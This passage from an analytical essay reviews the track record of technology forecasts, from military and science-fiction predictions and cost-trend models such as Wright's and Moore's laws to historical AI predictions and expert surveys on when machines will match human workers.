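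These numbers are so much higher than Fye's 14% partly because Kott and Perconti did not count early arrival as an error. If a system forecast in 1996 for 2020 was ready in 2003, they would score the forecast as a complete success. Under the 30% rule it would be a failure, because a 24-year forecast can be off by only about seven years either way. An army that wants to know which weapons it may face by 2020 may reasonably prefer the looser rule, but the two percentages don't measure the same thing.

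Kott and Perconti also removed statements too vague to judge, and they rewrote "it is possible, if research succeeds" as a plain statement that the technology will exist. These edits could raise the accuracy score, but they could also lower it by holding cautious forecasters to bolder claims than they made. With the hedges removed, nobody can check whether the forecasters were well calibrated.

Some of the 81 forecasts contradict one another. In the thriller and the magazine article, aircraft shoot down other aircraft with powerful lasers, while another author said that laser weapons would not be available on ground or air platforms. At least one of these forecasts had to be wrong, and one was quite likely to be right. Neither author was guessing at random, but pooling opposite predictions pushes average accuracy toward one half, however skilled the forecasters are.

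The same people scored every forecast by the same rule, so the differences between kinds of technology are more informative than the average. Forecasts about information technologies, such as sensors, electronic warfare and command systems, averaged 0.87, while those about physical technologies, such as guns, armour and vehicles, averaged 0.65. Forecasts about weapons fired at targets in direct view did worst, averaging 0.50.

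The two scientists admit a larger gap in their work. They didn't count technologies that appeared by 2020 but that none of the five authors had predicted, so a list of 81 predictions could score 100% even if it left out the most important technology. They consider such an omission as serious as a false prediction, since a country could lose a war because of a weapon its forecasters never mentioned.

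### The Big Three of science fiction

*The track record of futurists seems ... fine* (Karnofsky, 2022) responds to a common objection to Karnofsky's view that advanced AI could make this the most important century in history. People told him that past thinkers had been bad at predicting the future, so he shouldn't expect to do better. Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, asked a small firm called Arb Research to check the predictions of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He chose them because they are known as the "Big Three" of science fiction, a reputation they earned for their stories and not for the accuracy of their forecasts.

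Arb gathered 475 documents, about a third of the nonfiction by Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein, and scored the hundreds of predictions it found. Among those that looked at least thirty years ahead, about half of Asimov's and Clarke's were right, and about 35% of Heinlein's. Arb also rated each prediction's difficulty from 1 (already generally known) to 5 (prescient, with no trend to go on).

Karnofsky concludes that the record is mediocre but not hopeless. He found Asimov's predictions impressive, Clarke's less so and Heinlein's very bad. He acknowledges that there is no clear standard for a good record, so he relied on his own judgment of how hard the predictions had been to make.

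It is hard to judge afterwards how difficult a forecast was. In 1964 Asimov predicted that by 2014 people would be able to see the person they were telephoning and read documents on the same screen. He was writing about the New York World's Fair, where the Bell System was showing visitors a working picture telephone. A grader who knows this might call the video calls obvious and the documents clever, while one who doesn't might give both top marks. People disagreed even when they used Arb's scale. After Karnofsky had drafted his article, Arb lowered the difficulty rating of one of its examples, and Karnofsky still thinks the old rating was right.

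Easy predictions can inflate a forecaster's record, as they did Heinlein's. He got credit for saying there would be no time travel. He also predicted that people would still be looking for a cure for the common cold, but in another text he had predicted that they would conquer the disease, so one of the two predictions was certain to be right.

### Kurzweil's 86% and 7%

The software engineer Dan Luu reached a much harsher verdict. He scored people from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists, and everyone he scored had a poor record. The physicist Michio Kaku got 3% and the business writer Patrick Dixon 10%. Luu couldn't score several others because their predictions were too vague or too far in the future.

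For comparison, Luu added a few people he remembered as good forecasters, and warns that this introduces bias. The programmer Steve Yegge scored 50% and the economist Bryan Caplan 100%. Caplan mostly made very conservative predictions by betting against people with extreme views, so his score doesn't mean he is ten times as good as Dixon at foreseeing new technology.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil's predictions best show how much a forecaster's score depends on the grader. Kurzweil has claimed that 86% of 147 of his predictions were right, counting 115 as correct and 12 more as "essentially correct", meaning off by a year or two. Without those 12, the figure is 78%. Luu scored the Wikipedia list of predictions that a popular article had cited in support of the 86%, using the version from when the article appeared, and got 7%. The two tallies may not cover exactly the same predictions, but that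 alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

Vague wording explains some of the disagreement over whether forecasts came true. In a 1999 book, Kurzweil predicted that by 2009 people would typically have at least a dozen computers on and around their bodies, linked in a network. A generous grader can count the chips in a phone, a watch, a camera and a car key, while a strict one will count only what people would call computers, find one or two, and mark the prediction false. Both are grading honestly, but someone who made the prediction is much more likely to count generously.

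Other predictions are clear enough to be judged wrong on any reading. In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that life expectancy was growing by almost half a year every year, and that within ten years it would grow by more than a year every year. Luu points out that the true figure at the time was about 0.2 years in the United States and 0.3 worldwide. So Kurzweil was wrong about the current rate as well as the future one, and by 2016 he had moved the predicted date to 2029.

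Two outside projects, in 2013 and 2020, scored Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2009 and 2019, and their marks fell between his own and Luu's. From these results, Karnofsky rates Kurzweil somewhere between mediocre and fine, "too aggressive overall, but with some notable hits". Luu would not say "fine", but he agrees that Kurzweil expected things too soon, which he attributes to Kurzweil's assumption that nearly everything would grow exponentially or faster.

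Karnofsky and Luu also use track records for different purposes. Karnofsky only needs to show that long-range forecasting isn't worthless, and a hit rate of one half on hard questions is plenty for that. Luu wants to know which methods a person should trust when deciding what to work on. He thinks the poor forecasters applied one or two big ideas to every subject and never seriously examined their past errors, while the better ones knew their subjects in depth. His explanation is plausible, but it rests on a few good forecasters he chose himself, so it is more of a hypothesis than a result.

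### Findings that recur under different rules

The best-supported finding is that forecasts about information technology have been more accurate than forecasts about other technologies. Albright found this in forecasts from 1967, Fye's team found it for computers and robots, and Kott and Perconti found it for military systems, although the studies used different forecasts, judges and definitions of success. Albright credits visible trends in cost and performance, but Fye's team could not explain the pattern from their data, and Kott and Perconti call its causes "far from obvious". Forecasts about computers may also have been easier to get right because they were vaguer or less ambitious, and none of these studies rules that out.

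Two studies found that extrapolating trends was more accurate than expert opinion, but they come from the same research group and use the same 30% rule. Kurzweil also extrapolated trends, and he did terribly on Luu's scoring, so fitting a curve doesn't make a forecast accurate if the forecaster picks the wrong data or extends the curve to things that don't follow it. The idea that experts are better at predicting whether a technology will arrive than when has less support. It rests on Fye's study and Muehlhauser's reading, and Mullins' counts are evidence against it.

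No overall success rate deserves much weight. The same 81 military forecasts were 76%, 81% or 89% accurate depending on how accuracy was defined, and forecasters can raise any such figure by making safer predictions. Muehlhauser looked for a study of varied long-range forecasts that avoided these problems but found none. The forecasters he read had seldom stated probabilities, and most had no reason to expect that anyone would check their forecasts.

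## How well do past trends predict cost and performance?

Mullins found that forecasts from quantitative trends did better than those from experts, but a forecaster who fits a trend also needs to know how large its error is likely to be. Researchers have measured this error for the costs of many products by forecasting the later years of old price records from the earlier years alone, then comparing the forecasts with the actual prices.

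Most of this work uses two formulas. Moore's law began as an observation about transistors, but in its general form it covers any cost that changes by a steady percentage each year:

cost after t years = cost now × e^(μt)

Here μ is the yearly rate of change, which is negative when the cost falls. With μ = −0.10, the cost falls by just under 10% a year and halves in about seven years.

The experience curve, also called Wright's law, uses output instead of time:

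cost = a × (cumulative output)^(−b)

Cumulative output is the number of units ever made, a is the cost of the first one, and b determines how quickly the cost falls. People usually quote the learning rate, which is the percentage by which the cost falls each time cumulative output doubles. At a learning rate of 20%, a doubling multiplies the cost by 0.8, so 2^(−b) = 0.8 and b is about 0.32. If the 1,000th machine costs $100, the 2,000th costs $80 and the 4,000th costs $64. Saving the first $20 took 1,000 more machines, and saving the next $16 took another 2,000.

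The curve comes from a 1936 study of airplane costs by the engineer Theodore Wright. According to *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016), he attributed the savings to workers' growing experience and better tools, and considered only the repeated manufacture of a fixed design. Later researchers went much further and applied the curve to whole technologies whose designs keep changing.

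### Time or output?

In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues tested six such formulas on 62 technologies, from transistors to beer. For each past year, they fitted each formula to the data up to that point and forecast the later data. One formula made cost depend on annual output, on the theory that large factories make each unit more cheaply. Another, which combined time with cumulative output, fitted the old data well but forecast so badly that they dropped it from the comparison. A formula with more adjustable numbers can fit chance patterns in past data that won't recur.

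Wright's law gave the most accurate forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. Accuracy varied only about a tenth as much between formulas as between technologies.

The economist Devendra Sahal had already explained why the two laws might perform alike. If cumulative output grows by a steady percentage each year, they describe the same curve. Suppose cumulative output doubles every three years and each doubling cuts the cost by 20%. The cost then falls by about 7% a year, a steady percentage decline of the kind Moore's law describes. Nagy and colleagues found that cumulative output had grown at a roughly steady rate for almost every technology they studied. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that forecasts from the two laws usually missed in the same direction and by similar amounts.

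This matters to a government considering subsidising a product. If Wright's law describes a cause, doubling production sooner will bring the price down sooner. If costs fall with time for other reasons, the subsidy pays for more units without speeding up progress. Falling prices can also cause production to grow, since people buy more of a product when it gets cheaper. While output keeps growing steadily, a good forecasting record can't show which explanation is right.

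### How forecast errors grow

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, calculate how large the errors of a cost forecast should be. They treat the logarithm of a product's cost as a random walk with drift. Each year it changes by the average amount μ plus a random shock, and the next year's change starts from the new level. So if a shortage raises a price by 20%, they don't expect the price to return to the old trend line.

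In the simplest version of their model, the average squared error of a forecast is

K² × (τ + τ²/m)

- The error is the difference between the natural logarithms of the actual and the forecast cost.
- K is the standard deviation of the yearly changes in log cost, a measure of how erratic they are.
- τ (tau) is the number of years ahead.
- m is the number of past yearly changes used to estimate the trend.

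The τ inside the brackets comes from new shocks, which pile up year after year. The τ²/m comes from mistakes in the estimated trend, which do more damage the further a forecaster extends it. A longer record reduces only these mistakes. For a forecast ten years ahead, the brackets come to 30 with 5 yearly changes and about 13 with 33. Even with an endless record they would come to 10, because nobody can forecast the shocks. (A further factor, (m − 1)/(m − 3), allows for having to estimate K. It doubles the squared error when m is 5 but adds only 7% when m is 33.)

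Farmer and Lafond checked this with 6,391 forecasts for 53 technologies, each made from only five yearly changes and reaching up to 20 years ahead. The errors grew with the horizon much as expected, but the squared errors were about twice as large as the simple formula implied. They attributed the excess to autocorrelation, the tendency of one year's change in cost to resemble the previous year's, and added a term for it. They set the term's strength to 0.63 because that value best matched the errors, but direct estimates from the separate technologies averaged only 0.25. The model therefore matches the size of the errors partly because it was fitted to them, although a single value did work across all 20 horizons.

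Their main example is the solar module, the panel without its installation. A module cost $0.82 per watt in 2013, μ was −0.10, K was 0.15 and m was 33. Ten years ahead, the median forecast is therefore 0.82 × e^(−1), or about $0.30. By the simple formula the squared error is 0.15² × 13.03 = 0.29, and its square root is 0.54. Two standard deviations either way, a range that should contain the price about 95% of the time, gives $0.10 to $0.89. With the correction for autocorrelation the standard deviation rises to 0.73 and the range widens to $0.07 to $1.29. The same calculation gives these figures for other years:

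| Year | Median forecast | 95% range | Chance of a higher price than in 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | $0.50 | $0.19 to $1.28 | 14% |
| 2023 | $0.30 | $0.07 to $1.29 | 8% |
| 2030 | $0.15 | $0.02 to $1.18 | 5% |

All prices are in 2013 dollars. By the end of 2023, wholesale buyers paid well under $0.20 per watt for standard solar modules, which was below the forecast's median but within its range. That is only one success, and the range was easy to hit. Its top is 18 times its bottom, even though modules had been getting cheaper for decades.

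The forecast is still useful for comparisons. Suppose a rival product costs a third as much as solar modules and its price stays flat on average. The price of solar modules has to fall by a factor of three to match it, which takes ln 3 / 0.10, or about 11 years, at the forecast rate. After that, solar is more likely than not to be cheaper.

### Experts and the price of solar power

Experts know things that past prices don't show, such as which factories are under construction. In 2021 Jing Meng, Rupert Way, Elena Verdolini and Laura Diaz Anadon published *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*. They took probability ranges that experts had given for the costs of six energy technologies and made their own forecasts with versions of Wright's and Moore's laws, using only data from before each forecast. They then checked both sets of forecasts against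 costs in 2019.

The formulas' ranges contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' did. The formulas' medians were also closer to the actual cost for five of the six technologies, according to *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, an account from CMCC, an institute where one of the four researchers works. But both methods were too pessimistic, with medians above the actual cost in five of the six cases. The researchers warn against concluding that formulas generally beat experts, because six related technologies over at most ten years make a small sample, and the same policies and markets affected many of them at once.

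Solar power has the longest record of such pessimism. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* reports that energy models projected solar costs falling by 2.6% a year from 2010 to 2020, when they actually fell by about 15% a year. Over the decade, those rates compound to falls of 23% and 80%. Modellers had also assumed minimum costs for solar, and the price repeatedly fell below them. Experts who gave estimates in 2009 and 2010 were too pessimistic as well. Solar's cost in 2019 was already below their lowest figures for 2030, according to Savage, Davis and colleagues (2021) in *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts*.

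Experts underestimated how quickly the costs of batteries and wind power would fall. They forecast that battery packs for electric trucks would cost around $100 per kilowatt-hour in 2050, but *Using learning curves to guide the energy transition* reports that prices reached that level in 2024. For wind, Berkeley Lab's *Are We Underestimating the Potential for Wind Energy Cost Reductions* estimates a learning rate of 35 to 46% over five recent years, two to four times the long-term figure. In 2015, most experts had not expected costs to fall this quickly. In a 2020 survey, experts' cost forecasts for 2050 were half what they had been in 2015, according to *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs* (2021).

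Part of the explanation may be embarrassment, as with the engineers who avoided studying flight. The energy researcher Ajay Gambhir told Quartz that experts "risk getting laughed out of the room" if they forecast an 80% fall in ten years. Policy also played a part. Germany paid generously for solar power in the 2000s and China built enormous factories, so output grew faster than most people had assumed. Someone who correctly expected a 20% learning rate could still have forecast the wrong price by underestimating output.

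People who extrapolated solar's growth have made the opposite mistake. In 2015 Farmer and Lafond wrote that, by a simple extrapolation, solar could supply 20% of the world's energy by 2027. They contrasted this with an optimistic scenario from the International Energy Agency, in which solar panels supplied 16% of electricity in 2050. Solar supplied about 7% of electricity in 2024, and electricity is only about a fifth of the energy people use, so the extrapolation will prove far too high. The agency's figure will probably be too low. Farmer and Lafond did warn that output strays from exponential growth more than costs do.

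Some of the same researchers now use S-curves, in which growth starts fast and later levels off. In *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion*, Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues (2026) give a median forecast that solar will supply about 85 petawatt-hours a year by 2050, about as much as all the useful energy people consume today. Their range is wide, from 18 to 290 petawatt-hours, with the top 16 times the bottom. They consider even the most aggressive official scenarios too pessimistic.

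### Products that did not get cheaper

Farmer and Lafond report that the cost of electricity from new American nuclear reactors generally rose, by a factor of two or three in all, even though companies around the world built hundreds of reactors. For several decades, experts' forecasts of American nuclear costs were too low by about a factor of three. Experts were thus too optimistic about reactors, although they were too pessimistic about solar panels. The price of coal, adjusted for inflation, moved up and down by a factor of about three over 150 years, with no lasting trend.

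None of this appears in the test with 53 technologies. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 and removed 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement, including nuclear power, crude oil, gas pipelines and maize. The choice was reasonable because they were studying improving technologies, but they made it using the full record, and a forecaster in 1970 could not have known that nuclear power would be excluded.

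The original database has a similar weakness. Nagy and colleagues included every technology for which they could find at least ten unbroken years of costs and output. People keep such records for products that sell, so there was no cost curve to fit for Concorde or the flying car. Nagy and colleagues note that annual output rarely fell much for the technologies in their data, which would be unlikely in a fair sample of everything people have tried to sell. Farmer and Lafond got similar results after randomly removing half of their technologies, but that doesn't address this weakness, because both halves had been selected in the same way.

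How much this matters depends on the forecast. The 53 technologies are a reasonable reference class for a product that has already been getting cheaper for thirty years, but they would give a much too optimistic forecast for a reactor that nobody has built yet.

Forecasters can sometimes guess from a product's design which group it will join. For 2030, Meng and colleagues' formulas gave lower forecasts than the experts did for more modular technologies and higher forecasts for less modular ones. This fits Flyvbjerg's explanation of why solar farms stay within budget and nuclear stations don't. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method for products too new to have a record. Researchers ask experts how complex each component is and how much builders must customise it, then take a range of learning rates from older products with similar ratings.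 When the method was checked against the history of solar panels, onshore wind and solar-thermal plants, 83 to 100% of the projected cost ranges overlapped with the actual costs. Overlap is a lenient test when the ranges are wide, and people already knew how all three technologies had turned out.

A forecaster who has the correct learning rate must still decide which past production to count. *The structure of technological learning* makes this point about electrolysers, machines that split water to make hydrogen. Suppose companies have made 1,000 electrolysers, including 10 of a new type, and then make 990 more of the new type. If the new type benefits from everything learned on the old ones, all the machines count, so cumulative output roughly doubles and a 20% learning rate lowers the cost by about 20%. If only the new type's output counts, it rises from 10 to 1,000, which is 6.6 doublings,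 and the cost falls by 77%. Both assumptions can be reasonable, and a short price record is often not enough to show which is right.

### Jumps

A steady trend can also break when somebody finds a much better way to do the job. AI Impacts tried to count such jumps in its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last updated in 2020). The study measures each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. Suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year. If a new machine now reaches 800, that is 100 years of progress in 5, so the jump is 95 years. The study counts jumps of more than 10 years and calls those of at least 100 years large.

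AI Impacts examined 38 trends in about 21 areas, including ship size, bridge spans and the speed of messages across the Atlantic. It found 88 jumps, spread over 20 of the trends, that each equaled more than ten years of progress at the previous rate. In many cases the earlier data were too patchy to show a clear trend. Only ten events produced a large jump that clearly departed from the earlier trend.

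These counts don't show how often a typical trend jumps, because the researchers looked for trends that seemed likely to contain a jump. AI Impacts (2019) collected about ninety suggestions, many of them in reply to questions on Facebook and Quora. The researchers treat their results as a loose upper limit. Some famous advances were not jumps by this measure. Chess programs' ratings rose without a jump from 1984 to 2018, and penicillin caused no jump in the trend of American deaths from syphilis.

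Measuring jumps in years also makes small improvements look dramatic when the trend is slow. In the example above, a machine only a third better than the last one counts as a 95-year jump. If a quantity doubles every two years, as transistor counts did, a machine must be 32 times better than expected to count as a ten-year jump. The size of a jump also depends on the curve used for the past trend. The steamship *Great Eastern*, launched in 1858, was about 400 years ahead of a steady growth trend for ship size, but only 11 or 13 years ahead of a curve that steepened as warship sizes had.

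*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes the ten clear cases, of which the atomic bomb is the most extreme. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from half to twice the strength of TNT by weight. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as strong as TNT. Nobody could have predicted that figure by extending the curve for chemical explosives. Szilard, who foresaw the bomb in 1934, reasoned from nuclear physics.

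Other jumps were easier to predict by watching the right trend. Until 1919 the fastest way across the Atlantic was by ship. Airplanes had been getting faster for 16 years, but none could fly that far. When two British airmen made the crossing without stopping, they averaged about four times the speed of the fastest liner. Grace makes a similar point about intercontinental missiles. A missile that coasts unpowered for most of its flight has to travel extremely fast to reach another continent, so anyone following the improvement of rockets could have predicted a leap in speed.

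### Limits

Trends can also slow as they approach a physical limit. Chipmakers doubled clock speed, the number of steps a processor takes per second, about every two years in the 1990s. By 2004 desktop chips had reached 3.8 gigahertz. Another twenty years of doubling would have brought them to nearly 4,000 gigahertz, but the fastest now run at about 6, because chips at higher speeds produce more heat than anyone can cheaply remove. Over the same years engineers kept fitting more transistors on a chip. In 2000 the two trends looked about equally reliable, but forecasts that extended the transistor trend stayed accurate for much longer.

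A forecaster can calculate the limit for coal power in advance. Farmer and Lafond note that typical plants turn about a third of the fuel's energy into electricity and that fuel makes up about 40% of the total cost. If plants could somehow double their efficiency, they would need half as much coal for each unit of electricity. Solar modules improved by a factor of two about every seven and a half years.

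Some supposed limits, like the one Rutherford saw in atomic power, apply only to one method. Superconductors carry electric current without resistance, but only when very cold. Physicists thought a 1957 theory ruled out superconductors above about 30 kelvin. In 1987, as Grace recounts, researchers found one that worked above 90 kelvin, in a family of ceramics that the theory didn't cover. The minimum prices that modellers set for solar power were guesses of the same sort, and manufacturers have kept finding ways to use less material. There must still be some floor, since nobody can keep selling modules for less than their materials cost, and a shortage of purified silicon did push prices up in early 2021.

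A trend can also steepen. *From Sputnik to Starship* reports that the cost of launching a kilogram into orbit began to fall faster with experience around 2010. A curve fitted in 2009 would have missed this change. The paper's central forecast is that the cost will fall from about $3,800 today to $300 in 2040, but this assumes that the steeper trend will last.

### From a price to an ability

Even with a perfect cost forecast, a forecaster must also know how much performance a task requires to predict when people will be able to do it. The distance across the Atlantic was known, so a forecaster could use the trend in airplanes' range to estimate roughly when one would fly across. Usually nobody knows the required performance. In the 1970s an engineer could use Moore's law to estimate how many transistors a dollar would buy in 1995, but not how many a computer would need to understand speech.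 AI forecasters have the same difficulty when they extend trends in benchmark scores or time horizons, as a later section explains.

People can be wrong about how cheap a technology must become before it is widely used. Sequencing a human genome cost about $95 million in 2001, and for years researchers said doctors would do it routinely once the price reached $1,000. By late 2015 the cost was below $1,500, having fallen faster than the cost of any other technology in Farmer and Lafond's data. Most patients still haven't had their genome sequenced, because for most illnesses doctors don't yet know what to do with the result.

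## When have AI researchers expected machines to match people?

In November 1957 Herbert Simon told a meeting of operations researchers that he and Allen Newell, his partner in early AI research, expected a computer to be world chess champion within ten years, unless the rules barred it from competing. In the same period, they expected a computer to discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem, a computer to write music that critics would value, and most theories in psychology to take the form of programs. Simon and Newell published these predictions in *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958).

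IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in a match in May 1997, thirty years after the deadline. The theorem took about as long. In 1996 a program called EQP proved the Robbins conjecture, a statement in algebra that mathematicians had been trying to prove since the 1930s.

Chess illustrates how much computers still had to improve. In 1957 Alex Bernstein's chess program, running on one of IBM's largest machines, examined 2,800 positions in about eight minutes, or about six per second. In 1997 Deep Blue examined about 200 million per second. That is 25 doublings in 40 years, or one every 1.6 years. At that pace, computers would have become only about 75 times faster in ten years. But nobody in 1957 knew how fast a champion program would need to be, and the speed needed depends on the program. In 2009 Pocket Fritz 4, running on a mobile phone, won a tournament at grandmaster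 strength while examining fewer than 20,000 positions per second.

### Any work a man can do

Simon went further in *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* (1965), predicting that within twenty years machines would be capable of doing any work a man can do. He meant technical capability, and argued in the same book that automation would not cause lasting unemployment because people would keep the jobs in which they had the greatest relative advantage. In 1985, machines were still far from being able to do all the work people could do.

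Marvin Minsky, who helped found MIT's AI laboratory, wrote in *Computation: Finite and Infinite Machines* (1967) that within a generation the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". Both "generation" and "substantially" are vague, but hardly anyone would say the prediction had come true by the late 1990s.

In November 1970, the journalist Brad Darrach quoted Minsky in *Life* magazine as saying something more extreme, that a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being was three to eight years away. Darrach wrote that other researchers found this timetable too hopeful and often said fifteen years instead. Minsky later insisted that Darrach had misquoted him. The sentence from 1967 is better evidence of what Minsky thought, since he published it himself.

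Most researchers probably expected machines to take more than fifteen years to match people. In 1972 the British AI researcher Donald Michie polled 67 British and American computer scientists about when a computer would show intelligence at an adult human level, and the median answer was about 50 years. Muehlhauser reviewed the old predictions in *What should we learn from past AI forecasts?* (2016). He thinks AI hype did peak between 1956 and 1973, but that people now exaggerate it by quoting only the best-known examples. Collections of foolish denials that something could be built are selective in the same way.

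Governments also made promises, such as Japan's Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan begun in 1982 to build computers that could converse, translate and interpret pictures. When the project ended in 1992, it had produced fast machines for logical reasoning, but none could do any of those things well enough for ordinary use.

### What the doubters got wrong

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked Simon and Newell's forecasts in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), a paper for RAND. He argued that a chess master first sees that part of the board looks weak, and only then calculates moves. Similarly, he argued, people understand an ambiguous sentence from its context without applying rules. Dreyfus compared improving the AI programs of the day to climbing a tree to reach the Moon, because those programs worked by applying explicit rules to explicit facts.

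Dreyfus was right that the ten-year forecasts would fail. But he also wrote that no chess program could play even amateur chess, and in 1967 he lost to one, MIT's Mac Hack. He replied that he had described the programs of 1965 and had predicted nothing about later ones. His larger mistake was to think that a machine had to see the board as a master does in order to play like one, which Deep Blue disproved by reaching that level largely through searching possible moves.

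Dreyfus also said that digital computers could not translate or recognize varied patterns by following rules. Computers now do both well, but with neural networks that learn from examples. His defenders can fairly say that he was right about hand-written rules. Like Rutherford on atomic power, he had a good argument against the known method but applied it too widely.

The mathematician James Lighthill reviewed the field for Britain's Science Research Council, which paid for much of the country's AI research. He wrote in his 1973 report that discoveries in AI had nowhere had the impact researchers had promised. He blamed the "combinatorial explosion", in which the number of possibilities multiplies with each step a program looks ahead. A chess position allows about 35 legal moves, so looking six moves ahead, three for each side, means considering about 35⁶ positions, or 1.8 billion. He argued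 that programs that handled toy problems would therefore fail on real ones.

Lighthill called the general-purpose robot a mirage, and for the next 25 years nobody built one. But he also expected AI to break up, with one part joining engineering and another the study of the brain, and that didn't happen. The combinatorial explosion was less of a barrier than he thought, partly because computers kept getting faster. Game-playing programs can also skip any line of play that a sensible opponent would never allow, which at best cuts 1.8 billion positions to about 43,000 (35³).

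In 1968 David Levy, a Scottish chess champion, bet Michie and the American AI researcher John McCarthy that no computer would beat him in a match within ten years. He won the bet in 1978, though he lost one game. In 1989 the program Deep Thought beat him 4–0. Levy judged the timing better than Simon or Dreyfus, perhaps because he knew exactly how strong a player the machine had to beat.

In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), Douglas Hofstadter guessed that no program that could only play chess would ever beat every human player. He thought a program that good would need general intelligence, and might prefer to talk about poetry. Simon and Newell had also thought that chess required something close to human thought, so they took progress in chess as a sign that general intelligence was near. Deep Blue refuted both views by beating Kasparov even though it could only play chess.

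### Always twenty years away

People often joke that AI is always twenty years away. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala tested this in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012). Researchers at the Singularity Institute, a group concerned with the risks of advanced AI, had gathered 257 statements about AI's future published since 1950. Ninety-five of them gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong and Sotala reduced each to a single year, roughly when the author thought human-level AI would become more likely than not.

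More than a third of the predictions of human-level AI that Armstrong and Sotala collected gave a date 15 to 25 years away. Experts and non-experts gave similar dates, and the predictions that had already failed resembled those still open. Armstrong and Sotala had reasons to expect this, since psychologists have found that experts judge well when they face similar problems repeatedly and soon learn whether they were right, and people predicting human-level AI have had neither advantage.

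Armstrong and Sotala also tested the "Maes–Garreau law", the suspicion that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. They compared the predicted dates with each forecaster's life expectancy and found no tendency for the dates to fall shortly before the forecaster's expected death.

A sensible person could keep predicting human-level AI in about twenty years, so a cluster of such forecasts is not necessarily a sign of wishful thinking. If she thinks there is a 3.4% chance each year that somebody succeeds, whatever has happened before, then the date by which she gives even odds of success is always 20 years away. But if the yearly chance really had been 3.4% since 1950, there would have been only a 12% chance of reaching 2012 without human-level AI. The long wait was a good reason to lower the 3.4%, and people who kept saying twenty years needed new evidence to offset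 it.

The dataset also likely overstates how soon people expected AI, because someone who thinks it is near has more reason to write about it than someone who thinks it is centuries off. AI Impacts later cleaned the data and divided the authors into narrower groups, which revealed a difference that had been hidden when all experts were counted together. People working specifically on general AI expected it sooner than other AI researchers did, and futurists were about as optimistic as the people working on general AI.

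### Asking everyone

A survey can collect forecasts from researchers who would not publish one. In 2012 and 2013, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked four groups when machines would be able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. They invited 549 people, and 170 replied. The median dates were 2022 for a 10% chance, 2040 for a 50% chance and 2075 for a 90% chance. But 72 of the 170 had attended conferences on general AI, and only 29 came from a list of the 100 most cited AI researchers. Among those 29, the median date for a 50% chance was 2050.

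AI Impacts has run the largest series of such surveys. They define high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, a much higher bar than Müller and Bostrom's. The questions are about what is feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it. They have hardly changed since 2016, according to the *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023).

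| Survey | Respondents | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance that all occupations can be automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

The dates for the first three surveys come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, a 2025 journal article by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues. AI Impacts first reported the date from the 2022 survey as 2059. According to an earlier version of the article (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), that date moved by a year after small changes to the code and data. AI Impacts published the latest survey only in September 2026, as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Its dates appear in an account by the Hungarian news site Portfolio.hu.

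Survey respondents in 2016 expected HLMI in 45 years, and those in 2024 expected it in 18. They barely changed the date between 2016 and 2022, then brought it forward by 13 years in the year or so when ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out, and by another five by the end of 2024. If they had been weighing the evidence well in 2022, they should have thought their next date as likely to be later as earlier. Two large moves in the same direction suggest that they had been too cautious, although two moves are not many. They may instead have overreacted to chatbots.

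Forecasts for individual tasks changed much less. AI Impacts asked about 32 of the same tasks in 2022 and 2023, and the expected dates moved one year earlier on average, while the date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier. Grace and colleagues also compared 18 tasks with the forecasts from 2016 and found that the expected dates for 15 of them had moved later.

### How 2,778 answers become one year

The headline year comes from an average across all respondents, not from a typical researcher's answer. Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. The analysts fit each respondent's pairs with a gamma curve, a smooth curve that begins at the survey date and has a long tail into the future. They then average the curves, and the headline year is the year in which the average reaches 50%.

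If three researchers put the chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2040 at 90%, 40% and 20%, the average is 50%, so the headline date is 2040, even though two of the three think HLMI is less likely than not by then. The average also doesn't show how much researchers disagree. AI Impacts' uncertainty band around its average narrowed in 2023, but only because more people answered, not because their forecasts were closer together. Many respondents may not realise how wide the spread is, since only 10% thought they disagreed "a lot" with the typical AI researcher about HLMI.

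Adamczewski (2024) stresses in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that fitting a curve to each answer and averaging the curves both take judgment. The choice of curve matters most for distant dates. If someone thinks there is a 20% chance of full automation within 50 years, one gamma curve through that point reaches 50% after 155 years and another after 102. The first gives a 4.4% chance within ten years and the second 1.2%, and few people can tell those chances apart. AI Impacts usually asks half its respondents for the chances within 10, 20 and 50 years, so an average date 93 years away depends heavily on the choice of curve.

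The other half are given probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90% and name a year for each. In 2023 the people who named years put HLMI 17 years away, while those who named probabilities put it 34 years away. AI Impacts doesn't know which form is more accurate, so it gives them equal weight. The 2047 figure therefore combines the answers of two groups of similar researchers, which differed by a factor of two because of the wording. Even the 34-year estimate was shorter than the combined 2022 forecast of 37 years, so the wording doesn't explain the shift toward earlier dates.

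A third approach gave a similar result. AI Impacts asked researchers what fraction of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they started working in it. If progress continued at the same pace, the median area would get there in 19 years.

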